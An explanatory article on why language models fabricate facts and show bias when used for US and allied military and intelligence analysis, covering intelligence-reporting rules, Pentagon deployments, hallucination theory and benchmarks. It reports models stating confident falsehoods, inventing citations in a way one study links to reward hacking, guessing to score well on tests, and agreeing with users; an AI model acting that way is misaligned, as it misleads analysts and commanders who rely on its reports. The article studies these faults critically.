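# Fabrication and bias in language models used for military and intelligence analysis

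## Language models in military and intelligence work

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can answer questions, summarise, translate and write. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies began trying them out around 2023. The US military now uses them every day, mostly for paperwork, but also to sift intelligence and help plan operations. Two faults matter a great deal in that work. Language models sometimes state false things with full confidence, and they treat people, countries and options unequally for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence.

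### How the models differ from earlier military software

*Large Language Models and International Security*, a 2024 primer by Puscas from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, divides the making of a language model into two steps. In pre-training, software cuts a vast body of text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In Puscas's example, a trained model completes "United Nations is an" with "international organization" because those words are the most likely to follow. Some training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web, with far less text in some languages than in others.

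The second step is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples. People also rank the model's answers, a second model learns to reproduce their rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. The resulting model still writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Many deployments add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, so that the answer does not rely on training alone. Retrieval is an obvious choice for an agency with its own files. It helps, but Puscas reports that neither retrieval nor a larger model can eliminate false output entirely.

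Armed forces used other kinds of AI well before language models. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield* that early military models handled logistics, maintenance and translation. Image recognition software is trained on pictures that people have labelled, and it then attaches a label and a score to each object it detects in new footage. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for combining battlefield data, belongs to this category. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes it as a tool for fusing sensor data and detecting objects in real time. Scoring systems take a table of facts about a person, an account or a ship and return a number, such as a risk rating.

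These older tools make many mistakes, but of a narrower kind. An object detector with a fixed list of labels can mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, but it cannot invent a witness, as a language model can. Testers can also run the detector on a few thousand labelled pictures and count its errors. A language model has no fixed list of outputs, so a page of its output may contain thirty true sentences and a false one written in the same tone. And because one model can do so many jobs, an officer can use it for a task on which nobody has tested it.

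### Fabrication, faulty inference and bias

In a hypothetical example, an analyst asks a language model whether a shipment is suspicious. The cargo manifest lists 400 drums of sodium chlorate bound for the Rahimi Paper Mill. Paper makers use sodium chlorate to bleach pulp, but it can also go into homemade explosives.

The model's answer might also list twenty crates of detonators on the ship, when the manifest doesn't mention detonators and there are none aboard. This is fabrication, meaning output presented as fact without support from either the model's sources or the real world. Most writers call it hallucination. Computer scientists sometimes use that word more narrowly, for a mismatch between a model's output and a formally specified right answer, which Puscas points out need not be true of the real world. The broader meaning is the useful one for analysts because they need to know what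 is true in the real world.

The model might instead make a faulty inference. It could get every fact right, including the chlorate, but wrongly conclude that the cargo is meant for bombs, when the mill only bleaches pulp.

Suppose the analyst resubmits the manifest, changing only the drums' destination to the Robertson Paper Mill, and the model now rates it routine instead of high-risk. If the same gap appears across many such pairs, the model has a bias, a systematic difference in output linked to something that should not matter, such as a name, dialect, nationality or the language of the question.

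Distinguishing fabrication, faulty inference and bias is useful because different checks catch them. Searching the manifest for "detonators" exposes the fabrication in seconds. The manifest does list the chlorate, so catching the faulty inference takes someone who knows something about paper. Bias may not show even in a careful reading of a single report, and testers find it only by comparing many answers.

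### From collection to decision

The first stage of intelligence work is collection, the gathering of raw material from satellites, intercepted calls, informants and public sources. Language models play a modest role here, mainly searching public material and suggesting where to look next. The early intelligence uses that Puscas describes used open-source data, which anyone can read or buy.

Processing turns the raw material into something an analyst can use. Staff transcribe, translate, sort and summarise it, and pull out names and the links between them. Language models suit this stage best because there is far more material than people can read. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Desmarais that a human may not get through every piece of incoming intelligence, so the AI goes through it faster and people then interpret the results. However, a person who receives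 only a translation or a summary cannot easily notice what the model dropped or added.

In analysis, people weigh the material and judge what is happening or what will happen. A model can answer questions across a large set of documents, propose rival explanations or argue against a draft. In one demonstration that Puscas recounts, a US technology company loaded 60,000 pages of open-source material, including some military documents, into a system built on a language model and asked it about deterrence and the likely winner of a regional conflict in Asia. The system answered within seconds and gave explanations, but the quality of its answer was harder to establish than its speed because the conflict had not happened.

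Analysts then produce finished intelligence, a report that they have assessed and formatted for commanders or policymakers to act on. Puscas thought language models were more likely to help with early drafts than to write the finished reports. This is somewhat reassuring, although false details can enter a report through its drafts.

The last stage is the decision. Decision-support systems recommend or rank options, such as targets, while a person formally decides. Puscas describes battle-management software from 2023 that let a user query intelligence through a language model, generate possible courses of action and send them to a higher command. Such software can support the kill chain, the military steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It also merges analysis with decision-making, because the same screen summarises the evidence and proposes what to do about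 it. The finished report, which a sceptical reader would normally question, may never be written.

### What a US intelligence report must contain

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out its main rules for what goes into a report in two directives from 2015. *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of "tradecraft". Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from judgement, consider alternative explanations, address what the customer needs, argue logically, say whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports, be accurate, and use visual material where it helps.

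Uncertainty gets the most exact treatment. An analyst who gives the likelihood of an event must choose from a fixed vocabulary, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
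| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood differs from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A language model will use this vocabulary if asked, but its use of the word "likely" is informative only if the events it describes that way happen roughly 55 to 80 per cent of the time. Researchers call this match between stated likelihood and actual frequency calibration, and testers have to measure it.

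The rule on separating information from judgement is most relevant to faulty inference. A report on the invented manifest could first state that the ship carries sodium chlorate, which is information, and then that the cargo is probably for explosives, a judgement that depends on an assumption about the buyer. Keeping the two separate lets a reader ask about the buyer, but a fluent machine summary can easily merge them.

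Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement, estimate or confidence level depends on one. The note gives the originator, the date and an identifier precise enough for a reader to find the document, and it should point to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. The text or the note also describes the source's quality, including factors such as its access, its possible bias and the chance of deception. If the source is fleeting, the agency must normally keep a record for at least a year. The directive was written long before ChatGPT, but one of its examples is the transcript of a chat session.

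An analyst who honestly follows Directive 206 will catch a good share of fabrications, because there will be no document to cite in the endnote. But the directive applies only to types of report that agencies have placed on a central list. It also lets an agency send out a report without its sourcing in a crisis or in "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations". The agency then has up to 30 days to reissue the report with the notes, but many military decisions have to be made sooner.

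In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing open-source and commercial information that also covers generative AI, Federal News Network reported. The standard, numbered 206-01, treats an AI tool as a source, according to a practitioners' guide from Pangea Research. Analysts must document enough for a reader to judge the output. For a generative model, this includes details such as the version and the prompt, because rewording a question can change the answer. A separate ODNI directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, sets policy for the AI that the agencies build, buy or use. These rules bind only the intelligence community, so they don't cover a logistics officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

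### Office work in the Pentagon

Most of the US military's use of language models, by number of users, is probably of that last kind. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. The first was Google's Gemini, according to the launch notice, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan.

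The number of GenAI.mil users rose fast. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million users after two months. A later notice from the department reported over 1.6 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of "agents", which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported 1.7 million users by the start of September, out of a workforce of about three million. In late September, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cited a senior official for the two million figure. If both counts are right, at least 300,000 people joined within a month of the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok.

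The figure of two million users does not show how many analysts rely on a model to assess a foreign army. The new models have clearance only for sensitive but unclassified material. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon's own examples for Grok are market research and supply chains. A fabricated clause in a contract summary wastes money or time, and a colleague can usually correct it.

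### Analysis and targeting

A language model's errors are more serious in intelligence work because a false statement in a finished report can stay in the files for years, and other analysts may cite it. Errors are more serious still in targeting, where a strike cannot be undone and international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, makes commanders responsible for verifying their targets.

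Claude first entered military and intelligence work through the classified side of the US government. Anthropic told Desmarais that its model ran on classified networks and at national nuclear laboratories, and did intelligence analysis directly for the Department of War. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. Adding a language model allowed Maven, a platform for detecting objects, to also summarise information, answer questions and draft text. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field of warfare. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older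 data-analysis systems by September 2026.

Claude's role there is much less clear. American media reported that the military used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and later in preparations for the operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Verdi supposed that the tasks were fairly mundane, such as collecting or analysing satellite images. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US think tank, was surprised that the military had deployed the tools at all, given how flawed they are. Neither was speaking from inside knowledge. Schwarz observed that software, unlike a missile, is not visible, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far the military has gone in using it.

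Claude's role in this work is now over, or nearly so. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the planned switch. A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the replacement had already happened and had not disrupted operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar has a commercial interest, and Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes that he was speaking as a contractor to the US military. Changing suppliers does not eliminate fabrication, which Puscas treats as a limitation of language models in general.

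### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum from the Department of War (2026) sets up seven projects, which cover both office and battlefield uses. GenAI.mil is meant to give all three million personnel access to models "at all classification levels". Enterprise Agents is for office workflows. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. The other three projects are Project Grant, for deterrence; Swarm Forge, for new ways of fighting with AI; and Ender's Foundry, for simulation.

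Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out where they make mistakes. He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Contracts must allow "any lawful use". He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend.

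The memorandum calls for monthly reports on the speed of deployment, and for measures of usage and effect on the mission. It sets no explicit target for error rates, but it does order benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, which are to count heavily in purchasing. Hegseth presents these mainly as a guard against ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The officials who write the benchmarks could in principle also include tests for fabrication and for bias by name or nationality.

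### Britain, Israel and China

Outside the United States, the public record is thinner. In 2023, Adam C and Richard Carter published a study through the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. As Puscas summarises it, they saw five practical uses in intelligence: office assistance, software and cybersecurity, drafting reports, searching for knowledge in large collections, and analysing text. The study surveyed what could work rather than systems in service.

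In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations in Arabic. Training was still going on in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had put the model to use. The model is separate from Lavender, a system +972 had described a year earlier, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

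The sources disagree about China. Verdi and Khlaaf told Desmarais that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way. Puscas cites Chinese studies on using language models to predict how an enemy will behave in combat and to improve simulations, and press reports from January 2024 that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its own AI to commercial models. Both accounts can be true if "integrated" means fielded with troops, because laboratory studies fall well short of that. But "in any way" is too strong if the claim is also about Chinese interest in the technology.

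## How a language model comes to state something false

An analyst asks a language model who commands a foreign coastal brigade. The model's training text contains many sentences that begin "The commander of the brigade is Colonel", so the model produces those words with high probability, and a surname has to follow. If the training text named this officer often, one surname is far more probable than the others. If it never did, the model still gives every possible next token a probability, but the probabilities are spread thinly over hundreds of surnames common in that country, and the software still picks one. The next tokens have to fit a sentence about that colonel, so the model may also produce an invented year of appointment and an invented earlier posting.

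The finished sentence reads well because the model learned grammar, ranks and the tone of military writing from millions of examples. The surname had a low probability, but readers don't see that probability unless somebody chooses to display it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered with an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot responded that it didn't know. The researchers' earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports asking a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates.

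*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) attributes false statements to the goal of pre-training, which is to match the text that people write. The paper rejects, on statistical grounds, the explanation that they come from writing one token at a time, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can equally be written as probabilities for the next token. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind about named people will nearly always be wrong.

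### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements could also judge validity, because it would give valid statements high probability and false ones almost none. So where validity is hard to judge, a model will also write some false statements.

Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Now build a test. Half its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The language model "takes" the test by a simple rule: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate. For a model trained on text without errors, the theorem is then

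error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. False statements share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2E) of it. A false statement above the threshold makes up more than 1/E of the model's output, which is over twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the argument depends on calibration. Suppose 30 per cent of real text consists of true statements to which the model gives probabilities below the threshold. These make up 15 per cent of the test, and the rule misclassifies all of them. If the model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of its output also consists of statements below the threshold. True statements can account for at most V/E of the model's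 output in this range, and the rest of the 30 per cent is false.

For birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. Pre-training also tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. The argument assumes error-free training text, but real training text contains many falsehoods, which should lead to more errors.

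How often a model errs therefore depends on how easy the valid statements are to recognise. Spelling follows patterns, and language models rarely misspell. Counting the letters in a word also follows a rule, but a model that receives tokens instead of letters is poorly suited to it. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a later model that spelled the word out found the correct count of one. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from text that mentions them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year the novel *The Shining* was published, 1977.

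### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list all such facts missing from a model's training data, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate their share. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala apply it to training text. A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for statements it has not seen, about as much as real text contains. But it can't tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99 per cent probability,

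hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once in n training documents, F is the number of true facts and H the number of possible false ones. The formula assumes an unchanging world, independently drawn documents with at most one fact each, no falsehoods in the training text, and unseen claims that are all equally likely to be true. The model writes without a prompt and has no option to say "I don't know".

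Kalai and colleagues add questions and abstention. In their version each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with a single way to write it. If s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then, again with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Say a fifth of the birthdays in a billion training examples appear once. The corrections for E and N come to about half a percentage point each, so the model should get roughly 19 per cent of birthday answers wrong, less whatever δ is. The bound is also nearly tight, since the paper describes a calibrated method that does hardly any worse.

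The formula uses the facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how much the data leaves out. It doesn't predict that the model will get those facts wrong, and an agency can't calculate an error rate by counting the one-off facts in its archive. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experimental study of the bound, found that the size of the effect varied a great deal with the model and the data, and it treats the relationship as qualitative.

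The statistical argument also doesn't explain why models invent references, a well-known fault. Books and articles usually appear many times, in catalogues, CVs and other people's footnotes, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pre-training to cause the fault. Kalai and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that it occurs because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Later training may also contribute.

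### Why grading rewards a guess

Fine-tuning and human rankings then turn the pre-trained text-completer into an assistant. These steps remove many false answers, including conspiracy theories learned from the web. They also make models less well calibrated, so the formulas above no longer imply a minimum error rate. Assistants still make things up, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers score them.

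Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of those answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

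An examiner can fix this by deducting points for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and its successor corrects it.) An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under plain right-or-wrong grading, the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess.

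An analyst can also report a judgement with a 60 per cent probability as "likely", the term Directive 203 uses for the band that includes that figure. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstain is a deliberate simplification, and would like tests to cover hedged answers too.

Their 2026 paper tests the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a basic safeguard, in which the model answers each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent. Its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. Without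 it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, and would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but weaker evidence that they caused the guessing.

Human raters may push in the same direction. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models that developers build from their rankings inherit the preference. (Training on ratings can also teach a model to agree with its user.)

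*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested for this effect in references by putting 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. In the post-trained versions, asking for citations raised fabrication sharply, and by more than asking for a longer answer did. This is a problem for intelligence analysts, who have good reason to ask a model for citations since Directive 206 requires reports to cite their sources.

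It is still unclear whether reward is the cause. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. A model that has only learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request, whether or not they are real. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and observing the effect.

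*Do I Know This Entity?* identifies internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Altering these signals could make a model refuse questions about famous people or invent details about unknown ones. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the choice between answering and abstaining through ten open models. Some components in the earlier layers push the model towards answering, and others later push it towards abstaining, often too weakly. On average the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. These were small models, so the percentage is weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT, but the finding suggests that some fabrication occurs because a model fails to use internal information that a question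 is unanswerable.

### Why intelligence questions are hard in this way

Intelligence agencies exist largely to find out things that few people have published. The capital of a country appears in training text many thousands of times. The name of a deputy brigade commander, the week a unit left its barracks or the capacity of a fuel depot may appear once, in a local newspaper, or never. These are arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because knowing the names of a hundred other commanders doesn't reveal this one's. An officer who tests a chatbot on capitals and famous battles will get a misleading impression of its reliability on these rarer facts.

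The assumption that training text is truthful fails when people publish falsehoods deliberately. A government that plants the same false story on fifty websites gives it the repetition that normally marks a well-established fact, while the true account may appear only once. A model that repeats the story isn't strictly fabricating, since its sources support the claim, but it misleads a commander as much as a fabrication would.

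Sources are also sparse. If a dozen reporters cover an event, a made-up detail will conflict with most of their accounts, but if the only evidence is one intercepted call, the detail may not conflict with anything. Some questions can't be answered from the available material, such as what a leader will decide next month. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a properly encrypted message, which no one can decipher without the key, however intelligent they are, so the right response is "I don't know". Guessing on such a question in intelligence work is rewarded at least as much as guessing on an exam, and years may pass before anyone learns that the guess was wrong.

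### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval works well for rare facts that are on file. If the colonel's appointment notice is in the agency's store and the search finds it, it hardly matters how often the training text mentioned the colonel. Kalai and Vempala note that their theory supports checking a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text. Retrieval also supplies documents newer than the model or too secret to include in its training.

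Documents supplied to a model create new ways for it to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) relays a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied material or instructions. A model can make a faithfulness error by departing from a truthful document, or a factuality error by accurately repeating a false claim from a document an adversary forged.

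Models sometimes add facts that are not in the source document, even when instructed to use nothing else. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that this must happen, since a checker could compare each sentence with the document and discard those without support. It happens because retrieval changes only the text the model starts from. The model still writes by choosing likely tokens, and what is likely depends on its training as well as on that text. For example, a manifest that lists sodium chlorate resembles many news stories about bomb-making, which often go on to mention detonators, so a model summarizing the manifest may add detonators that it does not list.

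A search tool can miss a file that the model needs to answer a question. Nguyen and colleagues used a test that roughly matches this situation, in which each question needs several documents to answer and one of them has been removed. The model should say that the material is insufficient, but here too the models often leaned towards answering.

A model can make mistakes even when it has complete material. Suppose the search returns the manifest of the ship carrying chlorate to the paper mill, along with a police report on a second ship with a similar name that did carry detonators. If the model merges the two in its summary, it puts the detonators on the wrong ship. Every detail in the summary comes from a real document, so searching the files for "detonators" will seem to confirm the claim. The model can also still draw a faulty inference about the paper mill, because the search returned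 the manifest but no information about how chlorate is used in bleaching.

Citations only partly protect against false statements. A model may attach a real document number to a claim that the document doesn't support, which is harder to spot than an invented number because the link works. Naboulsi cites earlier research that put fabrication in commercial legal tools at 17 to 33 per cent, although those tools query a database of cases before they answer. A tool can search the right database and still retrieve the wrong document or misinterpret the right one.

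The longer a report is, the more likely it is to contain a falsehood. If each sentence had a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, a report of 100 sentences would contain at least one falsehood 63 per cent of the time. Long source files can also lead to errors, because retrieval software usually cuts them into short passages. A passage can lose the date at the top of the file or the note on page 90 that the informant later withdrew the story. The model's summary may then be accurate to the passage but still misstate the file.

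Agents pass errors from one step to the next. Suppose one step extracts a cargo list and adds detonators that weren't on it. The next step looks up the consignee's links to explosives, and a third drafts a warning. By then the detonators are part of the input, so a model that is faithful to its input will repeat them. If each of 20 steps is right 98 per cent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, only about two runs in three finish without one. Real systems that check their work by reopening a file or repeating a search may do much better. But the check has to use the original document, because the previous step's notes already contain the error.

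### Is fabrication unavoidable?

Kalai and Vempala's paper warns against reading its theorem as proof that all language models must fabricate, though its title suggests this. The theorem covers models that are calibrated in a particular way, which describes them after pre-training but not necessarily after later training. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never fabricates, though it could do little analysis.

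Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found within the same framework that giving up calibration would not be enough to eliminate errors. They attribute the errors to a model's tendency to produce statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. More training data alone can't eliminate the errors of a model that does this. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can work out a new truth from rules. The result therefore applies most strongly to names, dates and places, which make up a good deal of an intelligence report.

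Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation in 2024 to prove that any computable language model must give false answers to infinitely many questions in some formally defined world. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but dispute its importance. An infinite set of questions can have almost no chance of coming up, just as infinitely many possible sentences are too long for anyone to type. They show that enough good training data and a suitable method can bring the probability of a false answer as close to zero as desired. They are right that the 2024 proof doesn't explain the errors people actually encounter. But intelligence agencies lack enough good data on secretive opponents, so the 2025 result is less reassuring for their work than in most fields.

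A model can decline to answer, and developers can train it to do so more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues improved the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points with a small add-on that reads the model's internal signals. How well abstention works as a safeguard in deployed systems is a separate question.

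*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) formalizes the tradeoff between avoiding false answers and giving correct ones. Any system can avoid false answers by always abstaining, so what matters is how many questions it can still answer correctly. In some areas of logic there is a hard limit, because no program can say yes to everything a sufficiently strong theory proves and no to everything it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the rest. Imamura notes that this worst-case result doesn't predict error rates in practice.

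If an agency sets a model to answer only when its confidence is above 90 per cent, the model will not answer many of the questions analysts most want help with, and its users may be dissatisfied. Imamura cites experiments from 2024 in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

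## How often models get analysts' tasks wrong

On a hard test of factual recall, the best public model in late 2026 gets 79 per cent of questions right and about 12 per cent wrong. A year earlier, one of the two most accurate models got 39 per cent right and about 49 per cent wrong. Progress on summaries, images and historical judgement is harder to measure because fewer results exist for current models. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters.

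### Factual questions with the option to abstain

The recall test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model gets no documents or search tool, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

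A second model marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates two figures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

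hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67, so about 12 per cent of its answers must be incorrect. This version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models have therefore probably improved more since 2025 than the raw scores indicate.

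The table compares Fable 5.2 with two models from the 2025 paper. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published ones, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

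None of the test's subject areas is military, and in 2025 models from three companies led in different areas. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows, for example, who commands a foreign brigade.

### Why one "hallucination rate" means little

Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, although it gives about half as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures only how a model behaves on questions it doesn't get right. Haiku usually abstains on those questions, while Fable 5.2 guesses more often. But an analyst should trust an answer from Haiku much less than one from Fable 5.2, because more than half of the answers Haiku gives are wrong.

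A model can get an excellent rate by answering few questions correctly and abstaining on the rest. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate in the current ranking, 4 per cent, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, another tiny model had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. The net score has a similar weakness. In 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

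Other testers calculate the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each got 38.8 per cent right. Llama abstained on about 31 per cent and had a hallucination rate of 30 per cent, while Gemma abstained on fewer than 3 per cent and had a rate of 58.7 per cent. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, their rates would be about 49 and 96 per cent.

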